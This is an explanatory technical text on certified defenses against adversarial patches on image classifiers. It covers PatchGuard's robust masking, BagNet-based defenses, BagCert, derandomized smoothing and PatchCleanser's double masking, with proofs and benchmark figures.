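In *PatchGuard*, Xiang and colleagues used local logits to find out how patch attacks succeed. They attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. Each patch covered 3% of the image, and they tried five random positions per image. A local prediction is the class with the highest local logit at one feature.

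| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, clean images | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions, attacked images | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Wrong final predictions, attacked images | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

The patch changed far more local predictions than its size would suggest. Even so, over 40% of the local predictions on ImageNette were still correct after the attack, yet the final label was wrong for almost every image. This happened because the patch tended to produce extremely large logits for the wrong class at the features it corrupted. Averaging doesn't protect against such logits, since one logit of 500 outweighs 40 logits of 10. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, similarly found that universal patches, which work on many different images,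 usually led to feature vectors with very large norms, or lengths.

### BagNet

Most of these defenses start from BagNet, a network that Brendel and Bethge (2019) designed in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* to make a network's decisions easier to explain. They did not consider patch defenses. The name comes from "bag of words", a way of classifying documents by counting their words and ignoring the order. BagNet does something similar with small pieces of an image.

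The receptive field of a CNN grows with every filter wider than one pixel. In one dimension, a value computed by two successive filters of width 3 depends on five input pixels. If one of the filters has width 1, the value depends on only three. BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace most of the 3×3 filters. Brendel and Bethge trained BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, which have receptive fields of 9×9, 17×17 and 33×33 pixels. Each model computes local logits for every region the size of its receptive field and averages them over the image.

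The average ignores where the regions lie. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. BagNet often recognises a tench, a fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it. Even so, BagNet-17 ranked the correct class among its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about as often as AlexNet, the network that popularised deep learning in 2012. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. Both process about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because their layers shrink the image less.

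Certification relies on the fact that distant parts of the image do not interact. If two changes to the image are more than one receptive field apart, neither alters the other's effect on the logits. A patch therefore changes only the local logits of features whose receptive fields it overlaps.

### How many features a patch can corrupt

Let p be the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field and s the *stride*, the distance between neighbouring receptive fields, all in pixels. By the same count as for the bands in column smoothing, a patch would overlap p + r − 1 receptive fields along one dimension if one started at every pixel. The network computes only every s-th of them, so the number that the patch can corrupt is at most

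w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In two dimensions, the corrupted features all lie inside a square window of w×w features.

BagNet-17 has a stride of 8 pixels and produces 26×26 features for a 224×224 image. A 32×32 patch can corrupt a window of features with width w = (32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6, which is 36 of the 676 features, or 5.3%. For ResNet-50, the formula gives w = 17, which is wider than its 7×7 feature grid. A larger receptive field normally makes a network more accurate, as *PatchCURE* (2023) notes, but it also widens the window.

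BagNet performs poorly on small images, so Xiang and colleagues enlarged the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10 to 192×192 pixels. A 5×5 patch then becomes 30×30 pixels, and the window again covers 6×6 features, or 7.4% of the 22×22 total.

The window formula alone gives no certificate, because if the network averages its logits, the attacker can change the prediction by putting an arbitrarily large value into one of the 36 features. The three defenses differ in how they prevent this.

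### Clipped BagNet: squashing the logits

Zhang and colleagues' Clipped BagNet (2020) passes every local logit u through a function with a limited range before adding them up. According to Xiang and colleagues, the function is

tanh(0.05u − 1)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes −0.76, a logit of 20 becomes 0, and a logit of 100 becomes 0.999. Raising it from 100 to 10,000 gains the attacker almost nothing.

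At a corrupted feature, the worst possible outcome is a value close to −1 for the correct class and close to 1 for a rival, which puts the correct class 2 behind. If the patch corrupts k features, it can put the correct class at most 2k behind in total. Let δ be the lead of the correct class over the runner-up, added up over the features that the patch cannot reach. The defense certifies the image if

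δ > 2k.

The factor of 2 comes from the range of the function. In derandomized smoothing, the threshold is also twice the number of touched views, but there the factor arises because the lead includes the touched views' votes, which the attacker can reverse.

For BagNet-17 and a 32×32 patch, k is 36, so the other 640 features need a combined lead of more than 72, or about 0.11 each on average. This can be hard to reach because many regions of a photograph are background and give no strong evidence for any class. The rule also assumes that each corrupted feature does the most damage the function permits, which may be far more than an ordinary feature contributes.

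Squashing the logits also lowers accuracy on clean images. Networks with small receptive fields label few regions correctly and rely on large logits there. When Xiang and colleagues limited local logits to between 0 and 5, accuracy on ImageNette fell from 95.9% to 87.9% for BagNet-17 and from 92.5% to 73.8% for BagNet-9. ResNet-50 lost only 0.6 percentage points. The loss depends on the cutoff, however. Brendel and Bethge replaced every local logit of BagNet-33 with 0 or 1, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold. With a well-chosen threshold, top-five accuracy on ImageNet stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original.

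### PatchGuard: removing the strongest window

PatchGuard puts no upper limit on the logits. It uses the fact that the corrupted features lie next to each other and removes the part of the grid that looks most like an attack. This rule, called robust masking, treats each class separately:

1. Replace the class's negative local logits with 0. The remaining values are the evidence for the class.
2. Add up the evidence in every window of w×w features.
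3. Remove the window with the largest sum.
4. Add up the evidence that is left.

The class with the most remaining evidence is the prediction. The defense can remove a different window for each class.

This example uses a single row of eight features and a patch that can corrupt any two neighbouring ones. The correct class is A and the wrong class is B.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
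|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for A | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 32 |
| Evidence for B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Suppose the patch corrupts features 3 and 4, and the attacker sets the evidence at each to 100 for B and 0 for A. Under ordinary addition, B wins by 207 to 23. Robust masking removes the strongest window for B, which is the corrupted one, and leaves B with 7. For A, it removes features 1 and 2, which hold 9 of the 23, and leaves 14, so A wins.

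The attacker could try to avoid detection by raising B only slightly, to 2 at both features. The strongest window for B is then features 4 and 5, with a sum of 5. The defense removes that window and misses part of the attack, but B ends with only 6. The conspicuous patch worked better for the attacker, but it still left B with only the 7 it already had outside the corrupted window.

### Why the wrong class cannot gain

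Xiang and colleagues prove that this limit always holds. Call the window that the patch corrupts the malicious window. Let t be the evidence for a wrong class outside it, which the attacker cannot change, and e the evidence inside it, which the attacker chooses. If the removed window contains evidence e′, the class ends with

t + e − e′.

The proof considers four cases.

- *The defense removes exactly the malicious window.* Then e′ = e, and t remains.
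- *It removes a window that does not overlap the malicious one.* It chose that window because its sum was at least as large, so e′ ≥ e, and at most t remains.
- *It removes a window that partly overlaps the malicious one.* Let q₁ be the evidence in the clean part of the removed window, q₂ the evidence in the overlap and q₃ the evidence in the part of the malicious window that remains. The removed window has the larger or equal sum, so q₁ + q₂ ≥ q₂ + q₃ and therefore q₁ ≥ q₃. The class ends with t + q₃ − q₁, which is at most t.
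- *It removes nothing.* This can happen if the defense has a detection threshold T and removes a window only when it holds more than a fraction T of the class's total evidence. Then e can be at most tT/(1 − T), and the class ends with at most t/(1 − T).

With T = 0, the defense removes a window whenever the class has any evidence, so t is the limit in every case. The first three cases hold because the malicious window is itself a candidate for removal, so any window the defense removes contains at least as much evidence as the attacker put in.

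### Checking every window and class

The proof limits how much evidence a wrong class can have, but the certificate also requires a minimum for the correct class. The patch can wipe out all correct-class evidence inside the malicious window, and the defense can then remove more by masking a second window. Let t be the total correct-class evidence outside the malicious window, and let m be the most that any one window contains of it. If the attacker leaves evidence e inside the malicious window, any window holds at most e + m, so at least t + e − (e + m) = t − m remains after masking. The attacker reaches this minimum by setting e to 0.

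The defense has to replace negative logits with 0. Otherwise, the attacker could give the correct class a logit of −1,000 or lower at one corrupted feature, and that class's total score would have no minimum.

For every possible malicious window and every wrong class, the defender compares the correct class's lower bound with the wrong class's upper bound. If the wrong class's upper bound is higher in any comparison, the image gets no certificate. In the example with eight features, the bounds are closest when the patch covers features 1 and 2 or features 6 and 7, where A's lower bound is 14 and B's upper bound is 9. A's lower bound is higher at all seven positions, so the image is certified.

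A 6×6 window has 21 × 21 = 441 possible positions in a 26×26 grid. The defender checks them all by adding and comparing numbers from a single pass over the clean image, whereas interval bound propagation needs a separate pass for each patch position.

Equivalently, PatchGuard requires the correct class to lead each rival by at least m outside the malicious window. Clipped BagNet requires a lead of more than 2k, a constant that assumes the greatest possible damage at every corrupted feature. PatchGuard's required lead depends on the image and is small if the evidence for the correct class is spread evenly over the object. An image fails more easily when one small detail, such as an eye, provides most of the evidence, because the defense's own mask can remove that detail while the patch covers a second one.

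### Why masking clean images costs little accuracy

With T = 0, PatchGuard removes part of the evidence from every image, including clean ones, so its false alarm rate as an attack detector is 100%. One might expect this to cause many errors.

Xiang and colleagues removed each possible 6×6 window in turn from BagNet-17's features on ImageNette. Averaged over all windows, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 95.8%. The predictions hardly changed because BagNet adds up evidence from hundreds of overlapping regions, and the 36 features in one window rarely determine the label. For 7.3% of images, removing at least one of the windows gave a wrong label, but 4.1% of images were already misclassified with no window removed.

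The full defense lost slightly more clean accuracy, since it removes the strongest window for each class. For patches covering 2% of the image, masking lowered clean accuracy from 95.5% to 95.0% and raised certified accuracy from 0% to 86.7%. A detection threshold would avoid most of the unnecessary masking, but it weakens the proof. With the threshold T set to 0.8, a wrong class can end with up to five times the evidence it has outside the malicious window, and certified accuracy was only 6.2%.

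Masking had a larger effect on CIFAR-10, where masking at least one 6×6 window led to a wrong label for 27.0% of images, compared with 14.6% without masking. Small regions of these tiny images contain little information, and Xiang and colleagues observe that even people cannot recognise most of them.

The researchers also trained BagNet to cope with the mask. After ordinary training, they continued for 20 more passes through the training images, removing from each image the 6×6 window with the most evidence for the correct class. This teaches the network to spread its evidence, which lowers m. On ImageNette with 2% patches, Clipped BagNet certified 60.9% of images, robust masking with ordinary training 83.8%, and robust masking with the extra training 86.7%. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 7.1%, 13.3% and 26.0%. Most of the gain over Clipped BagNet came from the masking rule on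 ImageNette, the easier dataset, and from the extra training on ImageNet. The extra training did not reduce clean accuracy on either dataset.

Robust masking also works with other local features, including the column views of derandomized smoothing. A later version, PatchGuard++, uses feature masks to detect attacks. Xiang and colleagues suggest that medians or truncated means could replace the masking rule, since they are also insensitive to a few extreme values.

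### BagCert: counting regions

In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) object that Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard add protection to an already trained network and then need careful tuning. Their defense, BagCert, uses a simpler rule that they can also build into training.

The network is similar to BagNet, but its last step converts each local logit to a *region score*, which is 1 if the logit is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. A region can score 1 for several classes or for none. The network predicts the class with the highest total. Corrupting a region can therefore lower the correct class's total by at most 1 and raise each rival's total by at most 1.

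Let l be a possible patch position and R(l) the set of regions whose scores a patch at l can affect. For each region, let Δ be the correct class's score minus a given rival's score, which is −1, 0 or 1. In the worst case, the patch makes Δ equal to −1 throughout R(l). The correct class still wins if, for every rival and every position l,

sum of Δ outside R(l) > |R(l)|

where |R(l)| is the number of regions in R(l).

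Metzen and Yatsura compare this with a simpler condition, which corresponds to the one that Levine and Feizi use in derandomized smoothing:

sum of Δ over all regions > 2 × the largest |R(l)|.

The simpler condition assumes that the correct class won every region the patch can reach, while the stricter-looking one uses the actual scores. In an example from the paper, the patch can affect three regions and the correct class leads by 5 points in total, 1 inside those regions and 4 outside them. The image fails the simpler condition, which requires a total lead of more than 6. It passes the other, which requires a lead of more than 3 outside the three regions.

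Using the actual scores raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points for the same network and did not noticeably increase certification time. The defender needs the sum of Δ over R(l) for every position, and R(l) is rectangular if the patch is. A table of running totals gives the sum over any rectangle from four entries, so the defender does not have to add up the scores again at each position.

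Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took between 39.0 and 48.5 seconds on one GPU, depending on the receptive field, compared with 788 seconds for block smoothing. The paper gives 43.2 seconds for the best network, which has a receptive field of 7×7 pixels. Yatsura and Metzen's (2021) conference slides for the paper list 40.6 seconds for this network and 43.2 seconds for the one with a 9×9 receptive field, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

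On the same grid of features, BagCert's condition is as strict as Clipped BagNet's, because both require the same share of the largest possible lead. Clipped BagNet requires a lead of more than 2k when each feature can contribute up to 2, and BagCert requires more than k when each region can contribute up to 1. BagCert still certifies far more images, with 60% certified accuracy against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10. This is probably because of how the network is trained and because the step function lets a region contribute a full point even if its logit is barely above 0.

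### Training for the certified margin

The step function is constant except for a jump at 0, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to train the model. Metzen and Yatsura compute the scores with the step function but replace its gradient with that of the sigmoid, a smooth curve of similar shape.

Training then minimises

−min(smallest lead / number of regions, M)

where the smallest lead is the sum of Δ over all regions for the closest rival. The network is rewarded for increasing its lead until it reaches a fraction M of the number of regions, and gains nothing beyond that. This loss follows from the simpler of the two conditions, averaged over all sizes of affected area up to a chosen maximum. Training needs no simulated attacks and no fixed patch size, since a larger lead gives protection against larger patches.

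The margin M determines the patch size the network trains for. The best CIFAR-10 network has 32×32 = 1,024 region scores and uses M = 0.5, which corresponds to a lead of 512. By the simpler condition, that lead is enough to certify an image if the patch affects fewer than 256 regions. With a 7×7 receptive field and a stride of 1, a 10×10 patch affects (10 + 7 − 1)² = 256 regions, so the network trains for patches up to about that size. In the experiments, this network performed close to the best for every patch size tested and certified a meaningful share of images at 10×10. On CIFAR-10, smaller values of M generally gave higher clean accuracy.

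Training was sensitive to the choice of the final function. Metzen and Yatsura trained the model five times each with a step function and two smooth alternatives, a sigmoid and a softmax. The step function gave high accuracy every time. With the sigmoid, one run came close to that accuracy and the other four did no better than guessing. The softmax, which makes each region's scores add up to 1, was stable but less accurate. Metzen and Yatsura think this constraint is too restrictive for small regions that may fit several classes. On ImageNet, they also had to add a loss term that rewards scoring one class clearly above the rest, because otherwise the scores became almost the same for every class.

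### Features at the edge of the patch

All three defenses assume that a patch can set a feature to any value if it overlaps the receptive field by even one pixel. This simplifies the proofs but overstates what an attacker can do, because pixels at the edge of a receptive field take part in far fewer of the network's calculations than those at its centre. Xiang and colleagues show that this imbalance grows exponentially with the number of layers.

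Metzen and Yatsura attacked BagCert by choosing, for each CIFAR-10 image, the patch position and wrong class for which the certificate was weakest, then optimising the pixels of a 5×5 patch. The patch usually reversed the scores in the middle of the affected area but was much less effective near its border. Under this attack, networks with slightly larger receptive fields did better than their certified accuracy would suggest, presumably because more of the affected area lies near the border.

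Metzen and Yatsura suggest making the certificate less conservative by using interval bound propagation to compute tighter limits on the region scores, which would account for how much a patch can change each score. This would require additional passes through the network, which BagCert's simple bounds avoid.

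## Is derandomized smoothing a small-receptive-field defense?

*PatchGuard* claims that derandomized smoothing and Clipped BagNet are special cases of its framework. This is correct for how these defenses choose a label, but not for their proofs, and it is little help in predicting which defense certifies more images.

### How PatchGuard turns into a majority vote

PatchGuard's local features can be logits, confidences (logits rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1) or votes, where each feature gives 1 to its top class and 0 to the others. The defense removes a window only if the window's share of a class's evidence exceeds the detection threshold T, so it never removes anything when T = 1.

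The defender gets derandomized smoothing by treating each ablated view as one local feature, using votes as the feature values, and setting T to 1. Adding up the features then counts the votes. Clipped BagNet also sets T to 1, but its features are BagNet's logits, squashed with the tanh function.

The first reduction is exact only when each view casts one vote. Levine and Feizi also let views abstain or vote for several classes, which the framework can handle if a feature may contain any number of ones.

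PatchGuard's proof does not cover T = 1, the case without masking, because its upper limit on a wrong class's evidence, t/(1 − T), would require dividing by zero. The guarantee then has to come from the limited range of each feature, as it does in derandomized smoothing and Clipped BagNet.

The framework is also broad, since it allows any network with small receptive fields and any secure way of combining the features. Xiang and colleagues therefore count BagCert as another instance, along with a defense that votes over random crops of the image. Conversely, Metzen and Yatsura claim that BagCert could take its region scores from ablated or cropped views. But the framework excludes interval bound propagation, in which the patch may influence every feature of the network, and PatchCleanser, which masks the image itself.

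### What column views and BagNet regions share

Xiang and colleagues treat column views and BagNet as two ways to build a model with small receptive fields. BagNet-17 in effect applies one small network to a 17×17 region at every eighth position. A column view of width 4 has a receptive field 4 pixels wide and a stride of 1, so PatchGuard's window formula also gives the number of column views a patch touches.

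An experiment by Metzen and Yatsura supports placing the two defenses in a common family. They certified BagCert on CIFAR-10 with the vote-margin condition from derandomized smoothing, and its trade-off between clean and certified accuracy closely matched the one Levine and Feizi reported for block smoothing. Metzen and Yatsura found this somewhat surprising because the networks and training methods were very different. They suggested that both defenses might be close to the best this condition allows.

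Still, a "small" receptive field can mean quite different things:

| | Column view | BagNet-17 region |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: share of the image it sees | 8.4% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet: share of features a 2% patch reaches | 22% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10: share of the image it sees | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10: share of features a 5×5 patch reaches | 25% | 7.4% |

A column also runs the full height of the image, so the number of columns a patch touches depends on the patch's width but not its height. Because each view is a full-size image with most pixels blank, the base classifier can use the column's position, whereas BagNet applies the same filters everywhere.

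The separate passes affect training as well as run time. Processing every view of every training image would take too much compute, so the base classifier learns to label one view at a time. BagNet, by contrast, learns from the sum of the logits of all its regions.

### What the vote margin leaves out

The vote-margin certificate assumes that every view the patch touches voted for the leader. But these views are adjacent, so the attacker can't choose only the leader's votes, and some of the touched views may already have voted for the rival.

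Suppose that 23 of 32 columns vote for the true class and 9 vote for a rival. The votes are spread so evenly that any 8 adjacent columns include 5 or 6 votes for the true class, counting the last column as adjacent to the first. A 5×5 patch touches 8 adjacent columns. The vote-margin certificate requires a lead of 16, but the lead here is 14, so it does not certify the image.

Robust masking certifies it. The patch can remove at most 6 of the true class's 23 votes, and the defense's own mask can remove at most 6 more, so the true class keeps at least 11. Masking limits the rival class to the votes it has outside the patch's reach, which number at most 7.

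The plain majority vote would also withstand the attack. In the worst case, the patch covers 6 true votes and 2 rival votes and turns all 8 columns to the rival, so the true class wins by 17 to 15. The vote-margin certificate doesn't cover this image because it doesn't account for where the votes lie. BagCert's condition accounts for their location and would certify the image without any masking, because the true class leads by 17 − 7 = 10 outside the patch's reach and the condition requires a lead of more than 8.

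An appendix to PatchGuard compares the two certificates on a smaller example of the same kind, in which 8 of 11 predictions are correct and the patch can corrupt three neighbouring ones. The lead is too small for the vote-margin certificate, but the correct class still wins 6 to 5 under the best attack. Xiang and colleagues use this example to argue for robust masking, but it mainly shows the value of checking each patch position.

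When the features are votes, masking certifies every image that passes the plain vote's position-by-position check, because a window of 8 columns can't hold more than 8 true votes for the mask to remove. It also certifies some images that fail that check, such as the second one in this table. The scores show the worst case for the true class, which is listed first.

| Clean vote | Arrangement | Vote margin (16 needed) | Plain vote, each position checked | Robust masking |
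|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–9 | Evenly spread | Fails, lead of 14 | Passes, 17–15 | Passes, 11–7 |
| 22–10 | Evenly spread | Fails, lead of 12 | Fails, 16–16 | Passes, 10–8 |
| 23–9 | Rival's votes all adjacent | Fails, lead of 14 | Fails, 15–17 | Fails, 7–9 |

The last row is probably closer to real photographs, because an object usually covers a continuous stretch of the image and neighbouring columns of width 4 share three of their four pixel columns, so they will often vote alike. If 16 columns in a row vote for the true class, the patch can take 8 of those votes and the mask another 8. Robust masking then needs a lead of 16, as the vote-margin certificate does.

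### The same columns with a different rule

Xiang and colleagues measured the difference by applying robust masking to column views, a combination they call Mask-DS. For ImageNet and CIFAR-10 they used the networks that Levine and Feizi had trained, so only the way of combining the views changed. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Dataset and patch | Majority vote | Masking, votes | Masking, confidences |
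|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | 14.0% | not reported | 15.7% |
| ImageNette, 2% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 56.2% | 56.8% | 57.7% |

Mask-DS uses confidences by default, and with them it gains 1.7 percentage points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, masking the votes accounts for only 0.6 points, and the rest comes from replacing votes with confidences. Clean accuracy fell slightly on ImageNet, from 44.4% to 43.6%, and rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 83.9% to 84.6%.

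Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2023) found an even smaller effect in an independent test, reported in *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*. They trained their own networks on CIFAR-10 and ran the published code for both defenses. Against 5×5 patches, masking certified 57.2% of images and the majority vote 57.1%. Against 2×2 patches, the figures were 69.7% and 69.6%. Masking helped with row views but not with column views.

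Zhou and colleagues also object that a single vote margin leaves out the patch's location, which their own defense, MajorCert, uses in another way. MajorCert takes the majority label from three classifiers, which vote over rows, columns and blocks respectively. For each patch position, it lists the labels each classifier might return and checks that the correct label wins in every combination. Suppose patches can fool the row classifier only near the top of the image, the block classifier only near the bottom, and the column classifier nowhere. No single patch can fool two classifiers, so MajorCert certifies the image even though two of the three fail the vote-margin test. It certified 57.8% of images against 5×5 patches, again only slightly more than the majority vote, but its clean accuracy was higher, at 88.1%.

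Checking each patch position separately seems to help more when the views are small squares. For BagCert on ImageNet, replacing the vote-margin condition with the position-by-position check raised certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9%, with the same trained network and no masking.

Masking also has a drawback that voting avoids. Salman and colleagues call PatchGuard's guarantees "brittle" because they are tuned to one patch size and disappear for patches even slightly larger. The objection is fair when the features are logits, because an attacker who corrupts one more feature than the mask covers can make its value arbitrarily large. With votes or confidences, that feature could add at most 1 to the rival class's total, so the objection applies much more to PatchGuard with BagNet than to Mask-DS.

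### The same rule with a different model

Changing the model had a much larger effect than changing the rule. All certified accuracies in the next table are for robust masking against patches covering 2% of the image, or 2.4% on CIFAR-10.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column views | 15.7% | 79.9% | 57.7% |
| BagNet-17 | 26.0% | 86.7% | 47.3% |
| BagNet-17, ordinary training only | 13.3% | 83.8% | 31.7% |

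BagNet-17 is ahead by about ten points on ImageNet and behind by about ten on CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues attribute the reversal to image resolution. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images for BagNet adds no detail, so a 17×17 region covers only about eight original pixels, while a column view contains 128. Most of BagNet's regions therefore contain too little information to identify the object.

Other receptive field sizes did not close the gap on CIFAR-10. BagNet-9 certified 51.7% of images, but its clean accuracy was only about 75%. BagNet-33 had higher clean accuracy than the column views, at almost 90%, but certified only 42.7% of images.

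The ImageNet result depends on both the model and its training. Without PatchGuard's extra training, BagNet-17 certified fewer images than the column views, although its clean accuracy was still about 11 points higher. Xiang and colleagues could not give the column views the same extra training because that training requires all the local features of an image at once.

The ranking also depends on which features the models use. In the main comparison, BagNet used logits and the column views used confidences. When both used votes, the column views were ahead on ImageNette as well, by 79.4% to 74.1%. When both used logits, BagNet was ahead even on CIFAR-10, by 47.3% to 39.0%. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to training, because BagNet is trained to get the sum of logits right, while the base classifier is trained to label each view correctly. Both models fit the same framework, but neither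 works well with the features that suit the other.

A model with small square regions can do well even at low resolution. BagCert's best CIFAR-10 network has a receptive field of 49 original pixels, yet it certified slightly more images than Mask-DS.

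## How does PatchCleanser certify an ordinary classifier by masking twice?

Column views and BagNet regions limit a patch's influence by basing each prediction on a small part of the image, which lowers accuracy on clean images. PatchCleanser leaves most of the image visible. It covers one square of the image with a mask, runs the classifier on the rest, and repeats this with the mask in other places. Xiang and colleagues designed it to work with any image classifier and to return a label for every image.

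### Why one round of masking is not enough

Because the defender doesn't know where the patch is, PatchCleanser uses a covering mask set, in which at least one mask hides the patch wherever it lies. If the location were known, the defender could hide the patch with a single mask and label the rest of the image.

The defender still does not know which mask hides the whole patch. Every other mask leaves some of the patch visible, and anyone proving robustness has to assume that the attacker can choose the label each time. For most patch positions, only one of PatchCleanser's 36 default masks hides the whole patch, so the attacker may control the other 35 labels.

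A majority vote over the 36 labels therefore guarantees nothing. Trusting a single label that differs from the rest is no safer, because the attacker could leave 35 labels correct and change only one. The defender needs a way to test whether a label that differs from the others comes from a mask that hides the patch.

### The double-masking algorithm

PatchCleanser runs this test by adding a second mask:

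1. Label the image under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different label, keep the mask in place, add every mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time, and label the results. If none of the second masks changes the label, return it.
3. If no differing label passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

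Suppose a set has only four masks and the image shows a bus. The attacker places a patch that only mask 1 hides.

| | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 | Mask 4 | Returned in | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | bus | bus | bus | bus | step 1 | bus |
| Strong attack | bus | tram | tram | boat | step 2 | bus |
| Subtle attack | bus | bus | bus | boat | step 3 | bus |

Under the strong attack, "tram" is the most common label, so the algorithm tests "bus" and "boat". Mask 1 hides the patch, and the label stays "bus" under every second mask. Mask 4 leaves the patch visible, but adding mask 1 hides it and changes the label from "boat" to "bus". The algorithm therefore rejects "boat" and returns "bus". Under the subtle attack, it rejects "boat" for the same reason and returns the most common label, "bus".

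The test has to include every second mask, since the defender does not know which one hides the patch. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about MRCert, which uses a three-mask test for images with up to two patches. If that test accepted any two masks whose label stays the same when any third mask is added, an attacker could get it to accept two masks that leave both patches exposed.

### Two-mask correctness and the proof

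To certify an image, the defender checks a condition called two-mask correctness on the clean image x with true label y. Write each mask m as a grid of zeros inside the blank square and ones elsewhere, and write F for the classifier. The condition is

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every pair of masks m₀ and m₁ in the set.

The two masks may be the same one, so the condition also requires the correct label under every single mask.

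Xiang and colleagues prove that if the mask set covers every patch position and the image meets this condition, double masking returns y under any allowed patch. Let m* be a mask that hides the whole patch. The clean and attacked images differ only in the area m* covers, so they become identical once m* is applied, with or without a second mask. The classifier therefore returns y whenever m* is among the masks applied to the attacked image. This is enough to show that the algorithm returns y in all three cases where it can return a label.

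- *All the labels agree in step 1.* One of them comes from m* and is y, so they are all y.
- *A differing label passes the test in step 2.* The second masks include m*, and with m* in place the label is y. Since no second mask changed the label, it was y from the start.
- *The algorithm reaches step 3.* The label under m* is y, and it would have passed the test in step 2. The algorithm did not return it there, so it was not one of the differing labels. It must be the most common label, which the algorithm now returns.

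The proof requires only that the classifier always give the same label to the same image. It does not limit how many labels the patch can change or how confident the classifier is in a wrong one, so the defender doesn't need small receptive fields or bounds on the values inside the network.

Other researchers have reused the argument because it is so general. *PatchCURE* applies double masking to a network's intermediate features as well as to input images, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) builds on double masking to protect classifiers that give one image several labels.

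### A second round with fewer predictions

Step 2 can be slow if many labels differ, since each one requires a full set of second masks. Xiang and colleagues describe a faster version with the same certificate, called *challenger masking*. It picks two masks that gave different labels and applies both at once. If the new label matches one of the two, the mask that gave the other label is discarded. If it matches neither, the newly chosen mask is discarded. This repeats until all the remaining masks give the same label.

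On an image with two-mask correctness, the algorithm never eliminates m*. Whenever it pairs m* with a mask that gave a wrong label, m* still hides the patch, so the classifier predicts y, the same label it gave with m* alone. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 35 comparisons, or 71 predictions including the first round.

Challenger masking has slightly lower clean accuracy on ImageNet than double masking. The two can differ on clean images that fail two-mask correctness, for example when one mask hides the object and produces a wrong label. Double masking accepts that label only if it stays the same under all 36 second masks, while challenger masking can accept it after fewer checks.

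### How to build a covering mask set

The defender chooses how many masks to use and then makes each one large enough to leave no gaps. Along one side of an image n pixels wide, a patch of width p can start at n − p + 1 positions. If k masks share these positions equally, each has to deal with

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

of them. This number is also the stride, the distance between the starting points of neighbouring masks. A mask of width m can hide a patch that starts at any of m − p + 1 positions, so the required width is

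m = p + s − 1.

For a 224×224 image, a 32×32 patch and k = 6, the patch can start at any of 193 columns. Dividing 193 by 6 and rounding up gives a stride of 33, so each mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to end at the edge of the image.

The masks leave no gaps between them. The first mask covers columns 0 to 63 and hides any patch that starts at column 32 or earlier. A patch that starts at column 33 extends one pixel past the first mask, but the second mask also starts at column 33 and hides it.

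The same six positions apply vertically, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 masks. To certify an image, the defender has to classify it under each mask and each pair of masks. The order within a pair does not matter, so there are 36 + (36 × 35) / 2 = 666 masked images to check.

The next table applies the formulas to other numbers of masks, for the same image and patch size.

| Masks per side | Mask width | Masks in total | Largest share of the image that a pair hides | Images to check |
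|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 4 | 63% | 10 |
| 3 | 96 | 9 | 37% | 45 |
| 4 | 80 | 16 | 26% | 136 |
| 6 | 64 | 36 | 16% | 666 |
| 12 | 48 | 144 | 9% | 10,440 |
| 193 | 32 | 37,249 | 4% | about 694 million |

With more masks, an image has to pass more checks, but each check is easier because the masks are smaller. In practice, the smaller mask size has the larger effect. Xiang and colleagues varied the number of masks on 5,000 ImageNet images, using a vision transformer as the classifier. Going from 4 masks to 36 raised certified accuracy from 44.3% to 62.2% and clean accuracy from 82.7% to 83.8%. Certified accuracy rose steeply at first and then levelled off. Because the number of mask pairs grows with the square of the number of masks, they chose 36 as a compromise between certified accuracy and run time.

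### Why some images fail

Two-mask correctness fails most obviously when a pair of masks hides the object. With the default set, two masks side by side can cover a strip 64 pixels high and 130 pixels wide, except for a two-pixel gap between them. If the object fits within this strip, little more than the background remains visible to the classifier.

Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was generally higher for images with larger labelled objects. An attacker can hide some small objects entirely behind the 32×32 patch, and no defense can then reliably recover their labels.

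Size does not explain all the failures. Certified accuracy was 100% for some classes, including hamsters and African hunting dogs, but 4% for Appenzellers, a breed of Swiss mountain dog. A mask may hide the markings that distinguish an Appenzeller from similar breeds even when most of the dog remains visible. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) develops training methods that help classifiers handle missing regions better.

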